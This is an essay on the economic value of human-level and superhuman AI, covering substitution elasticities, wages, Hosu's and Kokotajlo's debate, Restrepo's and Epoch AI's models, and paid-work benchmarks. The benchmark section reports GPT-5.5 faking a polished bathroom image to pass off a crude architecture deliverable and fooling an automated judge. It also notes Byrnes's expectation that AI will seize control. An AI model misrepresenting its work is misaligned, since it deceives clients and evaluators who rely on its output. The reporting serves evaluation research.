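# The economic value of superhuman AI compared with human-level AI

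## What does it mean to value superhuman intelligence?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) notes that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build a machine as intelligent as a person within about a decade. Economists, engineers and the companies' own leaders disagree about how much such a machine would be worth, and how much more a smarter one would be worth. Suppose a laboratory of twenty scientists is looking for a drug against a resistant infection, and could hire either another scientist of similar ability or one who thinks better about the problem than anyone alive. The value of the ordinary scientist depends on how much work is waiting for another competent person, while the value of the exceptional one depends on whether better thinking would shorten the search. It might not if the team spends most of its time waiting for bacteria to grow.

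By late 2026, AI systems had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force is added. They had also put forward a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups, and had translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues, who list these results, judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match a person in every area.

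### Human-level and superhuman

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at about the level of a competent person. Researchers define that level slightly differently. Genewein and colleagues set it at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new memories. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new memories. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a series of levels. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult,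 and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

Employers can compare AI with people without defining "human-level" exactly, because they only need to know whether the AI can do the job that a particular person does now. The lack of an exact definition is a bigger problem for theorems about AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that nobody has agreed on which humans or tasks to use, or how to combine the scores. Some would therefore drop the comparison with people altogether.

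OpenAI's founding charter instead uses an economic test, which is whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The test also causes a worse problem for estimating what AGI is worth, because it makes economic value part of the definition and so partly settles the answer in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by testing cognitive abilities, and they say that a high score would not directly predict how much work gets automated.

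Superhuman capability is performance on a task better than the best people achieve. A machine can have it at one task and be hopeless at another. *AI as IA* (2025) gives the examples of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi better than any human. Neither could do an ordinary task such as booking a train ticket. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence, which would have to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Most of what people hope to sell as superhuman AI falls between Deep Blue and that standard.

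### Five ways to outdo a person

A machine can be more useful than a person without thinking any better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains his distinction between minds that are faster, minds made up of many smaller minds working together, and minds of higher quality. For economic purposes, it helps to use five categories: speed, quality, the number of copies and how well they coordinate (which together replace Bostrom's collective kind), and cost, which is an addition to his list.

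Quality of thought is the ability to do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do, however long they take. It differs from speed, which is the ability to do the same work as people in less time. For example, a machine that drafts an ordinary contract in four seconds is fast, but its speed doesn't make the contract any better.

Copies matter because training a person takes decades and has to start again with each one. Copying a digital system also copies what it has learned, so a company that has trained one good specialist can run a thousand, if it can afford to. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of the compute (the computing power used to train or run an AI system) for a fixed piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year, if trends in hardware and algorithms hold. At a fourfold annual fall, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in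 six years and just under $1,000 in ten, with no change in quality.

Coordination is the least familiar of the five. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how people and AI systems form firms, separates competence, or skill in a particular domain, from the capacities that let agents work well together. A firm with more cooperative agents loses less as it grows. In the model, better AI may at first shrink firms, because one manager can do more with a few agents. Once coordination passes a threshold, the market may suddenly tip towards a single giant AI firm. The model also shows that a well-sorted human team can beat an AI that is more competent than its members, because copies of one system share the same weak spots, while people's weak spots differ.

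These advantages can only partly substitute for one another. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Quality is harder to replace. If a proof is beyond a competent mathematician, ten more of the same standard may also fail, though a varied group sometimes finds an approach that no single member would have tried. Bostrom holds that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others. This is plausible over a long enough period, but it doesn't much help someone deciding what to buy this year.

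### Price, marginal product and total benefit

"Worth" can mean the price a buyer pays, the marginal product, or the total benefit to users. The marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of an input while the other inputs stay fixed. The total benefit includes users' surplus, which is the value they get beyond what they pay.

An imaginary town of 10,000 people can buy a vaccine for $20 a dose. For each of the 1,000 frailest residents, a dose prevents $2,000 worth of illness on average. It prevents $200 worth for each of the next 4,000 people and $25 worth for each of another 4,000. By then the disease hardly spreads, so a dose for any of the last 1,000 would prevent only $5 worth. The town buys the 9,000 doses that are worth more than their price. It pays $180,000 and avoids $2.9 million of illness, a surplus of $2.72 million. A dose costs $20, one more would prevent $5 worth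 of illness, and those already given prevented an average of about $322 worth each.

Now suppose that the factory burns down and only 500 doses exist. Bidding could push the price towards $2,000, a hundredfold rise, while the total benefit fell to $1 million. So the price of a good doesn't measure its total benefit. The same is true of wages, which are the price of work. A low wage shows that one more worker adds little where that worker happens to be, but the work of all such workers together may still be worth a lot.

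The computer scientist Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues that once machines outperform people at valuable work, the work will "cease to be so economically valuable" and people will find something else to do, as they did when farming stopped employing nearly everyone. This is quite likely right about prices but wrong about total benefit, because in Togelius's own example people still needed food after it became cheap.

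Official statistics follow prices more closely than benefits. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises work by Coyle and Poquiz on how gross domestic product (GDP) misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. A free AI system that gave excellent medical advice to a hundred million people might barely register in GDP. Company revenues are a good measure of AI's value to its sellers but a poor measure of its value to users, because they miss the same benefits.

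### Complements and bottlenecks

The marginal product of a mind depends on what it has to work with. A complement is an input that makes another input more productive, as a laboratory does for a scientist. A bottleneck is a scarce input or slow step that limits total output, however good the other inputs become. If the drug team has one incubator and every experiment needs it for a week, the twenty-first scientist has to wait to use it.

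Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. When σ is high, a firm that is short of one input can make do with more of the other. When it is close to zero, it cannot. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) calculates σ from a parameter ρ, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ), and imagines a firm that has 10 units of technology and 10 units of human skill. If both inputs carry equal weight, the firm's output is

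Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where A is technology and H is human skill. At the start output is 10, whatever the value of ρ. Now multiply the technology by a hundred and leave the human skill alone. With ρ = 0.8, which makes σ equal to 5 and replacement easy, output climbs to about 434. With ρ = −1, which makes σ one half and the inputs strong complements, output reaches only 19.8, and no further amount of technology can lift it past 20. Human skill has become the bottleneck. At that point a doubling of human skill would nearly double output, to about 39, so the value has moved to the input that did not improve.

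The same hundredfold improvement is therefore worth a great deal or rather little, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which economists do not know for AI and which may change. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats human and AI thinking as complements while people use AI as a tool, and as substitutes in all essential tasks once AI is capable enough. It treats both kinds of thinking as complements to physical capital throughout, because someone or something still has to carry out the instructions. Attempts to measure the elasticity have not settled much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity between research compute and researchers' labour at 2.58 under one specification and at roughly zero under another, using the same 27 yearly observations of firms. The two estimates imply opposite futures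 for AI research, and there is too little data to rest a major argument on either.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave this way of thinking its current name, "marginal returns to intelligence". The economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted the relevant passage that month in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Economists already speak of the marginal returns to labour, land or capital. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes to ask similarly how much more a mind achieves at a task, and how soon, when it becomes somewhat more able.

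The pilots are a slightly misleading illustration, because they concern the number of minds and the phrase concerns their quality. An air force with no spare planes has no use for another pilot, but it might pay a lot for a better one who is more likely to bring the plane back. A postal service short of carriers needs more people, but smarter carriers would deliver the letters at about the usual pace. The returns to more minds can therefore be higher or lower than the returns to better minds, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

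Powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, combines nearly all the advantages at once. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies that can cooperate, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If it cured a disease, the cure alone would not show whether the intelligence of the copies or their number was responsible. Amodei rejects both the view that such AI would transform the world within days, since experiments and construction take time, and the view that it would add very little. He expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so over time, because a clever enough researcher can sometimes find a way around a limit, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

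Offices may show a similar lag. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model in which firms at first underuse a new supply of geniuses, because managers have designed most workflows to run without anyone solving a hard problem. After the firms reorganise, the value of the extra geniuses depends on the demand for solving complex problems.

This debate rests on a disagreement about whether today's economy is short of intelligence. Agrawal and colleagues describe human intelligence as its bottleneck. George Hosu had argued nearly the opposite in "Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless", posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 October 2019 under the name George3d6. In an interview with the programming show Podcast.__init__, Hosu described working mainly on MindsDB, a software library for machine learning. The essay begins by observing that billions of general intelligences already exist,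 most of them for hire at low wages, and that few people think the world's main lack is more of them. Hosu answers the objection that a superior mind would be different by arguing that nobody can define superior intelligence well enough to aim at it, and that people with the very highest IQ scores have mostly achieved little of note. Hosu also suggests that intelligence may not be what we lack. Bronze Age smiths, on this account, failed to make steel because they lacked hot enough furnaces, ore and trade routes, and a brilliant machine would likewise have to wait for factories and for people willing to hand over resources. Finally, Hosu doubts that anyone could afford to train or test such a machine, whether on past data, in simulation or by trial and error in the real world. Hosu is enthusiastic about machine learning as a set of tools for particular problems, but argues against the belief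 that a general mind made of software would be of much use.

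## Is human-level intelligence already common and cheap?

Hosu notes that in 2019 the world had about 7.7 billion people, each able to learn new skills, teach them to others and invent new tasks. By Hosu's estimate, an employer could hire most of them for less than $2 an hour, and supporting one person cost between $5 and $50 a day, much less than the servers that train a large AI model. Since hardly anyone calls for a much higher birth rate, Hosu infers that 70 billion people would not be much better than 7 billion, and asks why artificial minds should be any different.

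Hosu argues that if the world badly needed more human-level intelligence, employers would be competing to hire the people who already have it. Wages for ordinary mental work would have soared, and hundreds of millions of capable people would not be out of work. He concludes that a firm that thinks it needs AGI should hire someone in South East Asia for a few dollars an hour. He adds that Amazon already paid people to do some of the language work behind its voice assistant, Alexa, because they were cheaper than software.

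### What an hour of work costs

Hosu is right that hundreds of millions of capable people lack work. UN News (2026) reports that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, expects an unemployment rate of about 4.9% in 2026, or 186 million people. This implies a world labour force of about 3.8 billion, less than half of everyone alive. The ILO's broader "jobs gap", which covers everyone who wants paid work and cannot get it, is 408 million according to Chronicle India's *The Employment and Social Trends 2026* (2026). That is about one in ten of the people who have paid work or want it. Global Issues' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026) gives a higher unemployment rate, 12.4%, for people aged 15 to 24 in 2025, and reports that 257 million young people are not in work, education or training. But Hosu's essay also says that most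 human intelligence "goes to waste", which is true only if waste includes jobs that use little of a person's ability.

The $2 wage is harder to check. The ILO's *Employment and Social Trends 2026* counts around 284 million workers living on less than $3 a day, but that measures household living standards, not hourly pay. Wage surveys are a better guide. *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2016) discusses average wages in 42 developing countries around the year 2000. Adjusted for local prices, these run from roughly $100 to $1,200 a month, depending on the country and level of education, or 50 cents to $6 an hour at 200 hours a month. A foreign employer pays at market exchange rates, which in the typical country cut the dollar cost to about a third of that, or between 17 cents and $2 an hour. Wages in much of Asia have risen a lot since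 then, so Hosu's figure was probably somewhat low by 2019, but it was still the right order of magnitude for much of the developing world, though not for rich countries.

An employer pays more than the wage. According to Our World in Data's *Average hourly earnings of employees* (2026), the ILO's earnings figures leave out employers' social security and pension contributions. If a firm hires ten people at $2 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, each earns $4,000. Contributions might add $600 per worker. Recruitment and training might cost $1,000 for someone who stays two years, or $500 a year. If the ten also need a manager on $40,000, that adds another $4,000 each, as much as the worker's own wage. Each worker then costs the firm $4.55 an hour.

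Schooling matters too, though employers seldom pay for it. Open Philanthropy's *Does putting kids in school now put money in their pockets later* notes that many students in poorer countries lack minimal numeracy and literacy, despite half a century of school building. It re-examines a 2001 study in which the economist Esther Duflo estimated that each extra year of school in Indonesia raised young men's wages by 6.8% to 10.6%. If she is roughly right, some labour is cheap because the workers were never taught skills that employers pay for. A firm that needs someone to draft a contract can choose from only some of the 3.8 billion people.

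### Why the same person earns more elsewhere

Even an accurate wage figure would not show what a mind is worth, because a wage reflects only what one more worker adds. How much a worker adds depends on machinery, roads, courts, well-run firms and customers with money. The best evidence of how much these matter comes from migrants.

Clemens and colleagues combined surveys and census records covering about 2 million wage-earners. About 890,000 lived in 42 developing countries, 620,000 had moved from those countries to the United States, and 500,000 were Americans by birth. For each country, the economists compared the pay of people who had stayed with the pay of people who had left, adjusting for age, sex and education. Their main comparison covers men aged 35 to 39 with nine to twelve years of schooling. They excluded migrants who had arrived before age 20, to avoid including the effects of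 American education. On average, weighted by the countries' working-age populations, the migrants earned 6.84 times as much as similar men at home, after adjusting for price differences.

Migrants may be more energetic or ambitious than people who stay, in ways that no survey records. The economists therefore measured how much the gap changed when they adjusted for recorded traits, such as schooling, and assumed that hidden traits biased the result just as strongly. This gave a lower bound on what the same man would gain by moving, which averages 5.65 times his pay at home and ranges from 1.7 for Morocco to 16.4 for Yemen. (For the median country, the paper gives 3.95 in its introduction and 3.48 in its results.) Under a much harsher assumption, the bound still exceeds 3 for 22 of the 42 countries. Several other studies have compared migrants' pay before departure with that of people who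 stayed, and none found that hidden advantages inflated the gap by more than 36%.

Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett call this gain the place premium. The first version of their paper, *The Place Premium* (2008), put it at about 2.6 times home pay for a Peruvian and over seven times for a Haitian. The published version (2019) puts the average gap for low-skilled men at more than $13,700 a year. Gaps this large can last because most people cannot legally move. Where workers can freely cross a border, real wages on one side are rarely more than 1.5 times those on the other.

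This means that low wages don't imply low value. A man who earns $1 an hour at home and $5.65 in the United States has the same brain in both places. But the finding also supports Hosu's argument, because $4.65 of the $5.65 depends on things that the man didn't bring with him. Another billion people in places without those things would mostly earn $1 an hour. Low-income countries already have the minds but are short of these complements. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reporting the ILO's 2026 figures, says that these countries are struggling to turn rapid population growth into productive jobs.

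The place premium is not an estimate of what AI would earn. It measures the wage gain for one additional migrant, and American wages would fall if hundreds of millions arrived together. It also comes largely from physical work, which software alone cannot do. Driving, cleaning, kitchen work and construction labour are among the most common jobs for Americans with little schooling.

Hosu could reply that a lot of mental work is now done over the internet. A company in Chicago can hire a bookkeeper in Manila, and if such companies badly needed more minds, they would keep hiring there until pay in the two cities was about equal. This seems to me the strongest part of the wage argument. Language, trust, schooling and the cost of supervision probably explain much of the remaining pay gap, but a human-level AI would need supervision too, at least at first.

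### Would 70 billion people be better than 7 billion?

Hosu treats "70 billion people wouldn't be much better than 7 billion" as another way of saying that adding brains "doesn't scale linearly", but these are different claims. Suppose the population rose tenfold overnight while the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same. In a standard textbook model, in which workers receive two-thirds of all income, total output would rise about 4.6-fold and wages would fall by 54%. Someone who looked only at wages would conclude that the newcomers were hardly needed, despite the large rise in output.

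That calculation also leaves out new ideas, which may be the main thing that extra minds supply. Everyone can use an idea at once, while a machine can serve only so many workers. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory on this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population makes faster technical progress. For most of history, better technology meant that the land could feed more people, so population growth should have sped up as the population rose, and it did until about the 1960s.

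Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another around 12,000 years ago. By 1500 the largest, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. On tiny Flinders Island the people had died out. This is suggestive at best, because there are only five cases and the larger regions also had more plants and animals to domesticate. Still, Hosu's own example also suggests that having more people helps. Hosu writes that if Max Planck had never lived, someone else would soon have worked out the beginnings of quantum mechanics. That is a good reason to doubt that any one genius is essential, but it depends on there being plenty of other physicists.

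The dilemma about wages also looks different over a longer period, because pay for ordinary work rose sharply as the population grew. Since 1800, the world's population has grown nearly eightfold, from about one billion, while average income has risen more than tenfold. This doesn't prove that the extra people caused the rise, since richer societies could also feed more people, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that more people add nothing.

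Progress has not kept accelerating, though. Charles Jones pointed out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the number of researchers had grown enormously without a matching rise in economic growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers, which for the whole economy they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Computer chips show the same pattern. Keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

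Their model makes it possible to put a rough number on Hosu's claim. It says that

growth rate of technology = α × S ÷ A^β

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the American economy as a whole the estimate is about 3.1, so each 1% improvement in technology makes the next one about 3.1% harder. Take a world of 7 billion in which technology improves by 1% a year, and compare it with a world of 70 billion that has the same share of researchers. If both populations then stay constant, the results are as follows.

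| | 7 billion people | 70 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first year | 1% | 10% |
| Total improvement after 10 years | 9% | 58% |
| Total improvement after 50 years | 35% | 147% |

In the long run, the larger world's technology would be about 2.1 times as advanced as the smaller one's (10 to the power of 1/3.1). That is far less than ten times the technology from ten times the minds, as Hosu expected, but it is still a large gain, and everybody would share it. Crowding on the same land would cancel part of the gain. The calculation also assumes that the new researchers would be as well taught and equipped as the existing ones, and the place premium suggests this would take heavy investment.

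Falling research productivity is therefore weaker support for Hosu than it looks. It means that each extra researcher contributes less than the last, but also that the economy has needed more and more researchers just to keep growing. In Jones's models, growth eventually fades if the number of researchers stops rising. Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) extends this argument, warning that living standards could stagnate if the world's population shrinks. Some economists are now worried about a severe lack of humans, contrary to Hosu's claim that nobody ever complains of one.

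### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and became known for forecasts of AI progress, wrote the most detailed reply to the essay in the comments under it. On the number of minds, he agreed that brains do not scale linearly but thought that they scale "to some significant extent", which fits the numbers above. He could not see why wages had to skyrocket if 70 billion people would be better than 7 billion. He also denied that people can do everything that matters. He said that nobody can reliably make a film that will take $10 million this summer, or pick the best of a thousand stocks for the coming year, though both tasks are well defined.

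Kokotajlo's main objection was that adding an artificial mind need not be like adding one more person. It could be faster, cheaper or better at working in teams, and he thought these advantages would make AGI "world-shakingly powerful" even if it were no smarter than he was. He accepted that testing such a machine would use real resources, but so did testing the AI systems of the day, and that had not held them back much. He agreed that factories and laboratories would eventually limit what it could do, but thought there was a lot of room for improvement before then. He also complained that several of Hosu's arguments would equally imply that ordinary machine learning is of little use, which Hosu did not believe.

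Hosu conceded some points in reply, writing that the passage about billions of existing minds was only a premise and was never meant to stand alone. Hosu meant it to show that, given how human minds scale, nobody can take the usefulness of AGI for granted. Hosu compared it to pointing out that planes have flown through the clouds without finding any gods, which proves nothing by itself but may be worth saying to people who assume that gods are there. Hosu also held that trials in the physical world would be slow and expensive because nobody can speed up real life. In response to the objection that the argument proves too much, Hosu expected AI to bring real progress and disagreed only with people who seemed to expect a hundred million times more. This position is much easier to defend than the essay's title, but it gives no reason to think that a cheap, fast machine of ordinary ability would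 be useless.

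## What would a machine that only matched people be worth?

An employer would have reasons to pay for a machine that did a job only as well as a person. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a machine that runs day and night works 8,760, so one copy could fill more than four jobs. An accountancy firm that needs 40 people for two months of tax season and 10 for the rest of the year could rent 30 extra copies for those two months instead of training temporary staff every year. If the work can be split into equal, separate parts, 300 copies could also finish in an hour what would take one person nearly two months.

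Copying also spreads the cost of training over more work. If a company spends $100 million training a bookkeeping system, that adds $10 to the cost of each hour of work if the copies work 10 million hours in total, but only 10 cents if they work a billion. The main remaining cost is compute, and Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed piece of work to fall at least fourfold each year.

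### An hour of work for $3

Suppose a firm buys 100 hours of office work a month at $30 an hour. A machine then does the work equally well for $3 an hour, and the firm buys 300 hours. It saves $27 on each of the first 100 hours, or $2,700. The other 200 hours go on work that wasn't worth $30 an hour, such as checking every invoice instead of a sample. If demand is linear, the value of these hours falls steadily from $30 for the first to $3 for the last, so the firm gains an average of $13.50 on each, or another $2,700. In total it is $5,400 a month better off, although its bill has fallen by only $2,100, from $3,000 to $900.

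If the people who used to do the work find jobs that pay $22 an hour, they lose $800 in total, and the net gain is $4,600. If they find no other work, they lose $3,000 and the net gain is $2,400. The firm's share depends on competition among sellers. A single seller would profit most by charging about $23, which would leave the firm only about $840 better off.

Further price cuts are worth much less. If the price fell fourfold a year for two more years, the machine would cost 19 cents an hour, and the firm would gain about another $870 a month. If the work were free, the gain would be $933. But if the machine's work improved enough to be worth $10 an hour more to the firm, the gain would be about $3,370. These figures depend on the straight demand line, and firms may find uses for very cheap work that nobody has thought of yet. Still, a firm that already pays $3 an hour can save at most $3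 an hour, so large further gains have to come from new uses or better work.

### Restrepo's model of an AGI economy

The example leaves wages in the rest of the economy unchanged, which would be unreasonable if machines could do every job. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models that case. He starts from two premises: some finite amount of compute can replace a person at every kind of work, and the total supply of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work,

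X = L + Q ÷ α

where X is the amount of work done, L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. AGI, in this model, means that α is finite for all work, though it may be enormous. Restrepo applies this even to therapy, where a tireless system that knew the patient perfectly might make up for its lack of a human touch. The model also covers physical work, with computers controlling machines. Software that could only write and talk would not satisfy the first premise.

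Restrepo then separates the bottleneck work that growth depends on from supplementary work. Output cannot grow without limit unless bottleneck work also keeps expanding or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed as the economy grows, and its price need not rise without limit. Restrepo suggests that the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

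In the long run, compute takes on all the bottleneck work. If people kept every delivery job while compute did everything else, goods would pile up in warehouses as compute grew. Each extra delivery would become more valuable, until using compute for deliveries was worthwhile, however inefficient it was at them. People may keep some supplementary work because it never becomes valuable enough to justify the compute.

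If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = v × (Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace the whole workforce, and v is the output from one unit of compute. Supplementary work that stays with people adds a further term, which is smaller than the cost of replacing them. Take an economy of 100 workers, each replaceable by one unit of compute, in which a unit produces $40,000 a year.

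| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8 million | $40,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $40 million | $40,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $400 million | $40,000 | 1% |

Output is linear in compute because Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and no scarce inputs besides compute and labour. Wages settle at the cost of the compute that could replace the worker because employers compete, and people and machines are perfect substitutes within each kind of work. No employer would pay a worker $50,000 for work that $40,000 of compute can do. The labour share approaches zero only because compute keeps growing while the workforce does not. If compute stopped growing at 900 units, workers would keep their 10% share permanently.

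If the premises hold, an unlimited supply of machines that think no better than people is enough for unlimited growth. When Restrepo lets compute do science as well, output grows even faster, at 1 + 1/β times the growth rate of compute, where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for the American economy, compute growing at 10% a year would produce output growth of about 13%.

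Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much as a group. Individual workers can still lose. If the supply of compute limits automation, wages change gradually. If the obstacle is working out how to automate each task, a worker's pay can drop suddenly once machines can do the last task that only people could do.

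The labour share could take a long time to collapse. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21, a 2023 figure. At those rates, the computers could have replaced between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Replacing all 3.8 billion workers would take at least 38,000 times as much compute, unless AI needs far less than a brain does.

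### Could wages fall below subsistence?

The zone without AGI would need land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if these are scarce, because the zone would then have to outbid the machines for them, but he expects AGI to increase the supply of such inputs. The research group Epoch AI has published a more pessimistic argument, with estimated chances of roughly 1 in 3 that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years.

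The argument uses a standard production function,

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

in which A is technology, L is labour (human and artificial), K is physical capital and W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. The wage is labour's marginal product. Suppose the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AGI multiplies the labour supply by a hundred. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If factories, roads and other capital also grow a hundredfold, wages fall by 37%, and a 58% improvement in technology would cancel the fall. The short-run danger is therefore that AI spreads faster than anyone can build the capital it works with.

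Over a longer period, Epoch AI expects technology to stop offsetting the fall in wages. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth has to slow at some point. Land would still be scarce, and more AI workers would keep pushing wages down. If all workers were human, wages could not stay below the cost of food, because the population would shrink. But AI systems run on electricity and may do more work than people per unit of energy, so they could keep wages below that level.

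Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work for which they give up less other output than AI would. Epoch AI accepts this but points out that it guarantees only that trade benefits both sides, and a person could still earn too little to eat. The forecast is about wages, not living standards, since people might still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. The 20-year estimate looks high to me given how much depends on robots and construction, but the long-run argument is hard to fault if land stays scarce and AI labour can keep growing.

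### Byrnes's trilemma

Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, asks what the chips, electricity and remotely controlled robots that make up an artificial worker would cost. Two well-supported economic principles give opposite answers. The first is that the amount of work is not fixed. When the population grows, people find new productive things to do, and labour keeps its value. On this principle, artificial workers should stay expensive and human workers should stay well paid. The second is that manufacturers respond to demand by making more of a product, and usually learn to make it more cheaply. This would make artificial workers cheap, and people would have to compete with them. Byrnes guesses that an artificial worker would cost well under $0.10 an hour.

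The price at any moment depends on whether new uses or new supply grow faster. If the price is high, factories have a strong reason to build more artificial workers. If it is low, entrepreneurs, some of them artificial, have a strong reason to find more work for them. Byrnes concludes that supply and uses would grow together, and that the world economy would expand by far more than 100% a year. This conflicts with a third principle, that growth near that rate is absurd, which Byrnes rejects. However, he expects AI to seize control, which would make the question moot.

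Restrepo's model avoids the collision by taking the growth of compute as given. In that model, an extra unit of compute earns the same amount however many units already exist. If building one cost much less than it earned, investors would build as fast as they physically could, and output would grow rapidly too. The main question is then how fast they could build, which depends only partly on having more labour of ordinary quality.

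A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that calling wages "high" or "low" means little without saying what they are measured against. Human pay could fall as a share of the economy and still buy more manufactured goods each year, if those goods got cheaper fast enough. Rich owners of capital might also pay for some work specifically because a human does it, just as audiences still watch human chess players. Byrnes broadly agreed, provided that some people still own capital and laws still protect them. He noted that their income would then no longer come mainly from work.

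### Tests on paid work

Current AI systems are still some way from Restrepo's first premise, but several organisations have tested them on paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used tasks drawn from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, covering 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. It found that the best models of late 2025 were approaching the experts in the quality of their work, and that models with human oversight could work faster and more cheaply than experts alone.

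Checking the machine's work and redoing its failures take up a large part of the saving. In the earlier example, a person does the job in an hour for $30. If the machine costs $3, a person needs ten minutes ($5) to check its work, and half of its attempts fail and a person has to redo them, the average cost is $3 + $5 + $15, or $23. Making the machine free would save another $3, while raising its success rate from 50% to 80% would save $9.

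The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the 240 projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $583 each. When the index came out, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%.

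The center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project and the other two up to $50. A client who tries Fable 5 first and hires a professional whenever it fails would avoid a $583 fee 15.8% of the time, saving an average of $92 per project. If the AI spends its full $150, the client would do better to hire the professional straight away. At that price, Fable 5 would need to succeed on about 26% of projects to break even, not counting the cost of checking its work. Opus 4.8 would save an average of $48 per project and spend up to $50. These figures are rough because the budgets are upper limits and a sensible client would give the AI only the kinds of project it does well.

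Checking the work is difficult. The center built an automated judge, tuned it on older models and found that it overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge can detect this only by opening the file in the right program.

The index also shows no tendency for AI to fail more often on longer projects. This fits poorly with the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. The evaluation nonprofit METR defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks in November 2026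 that would take people far longer, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

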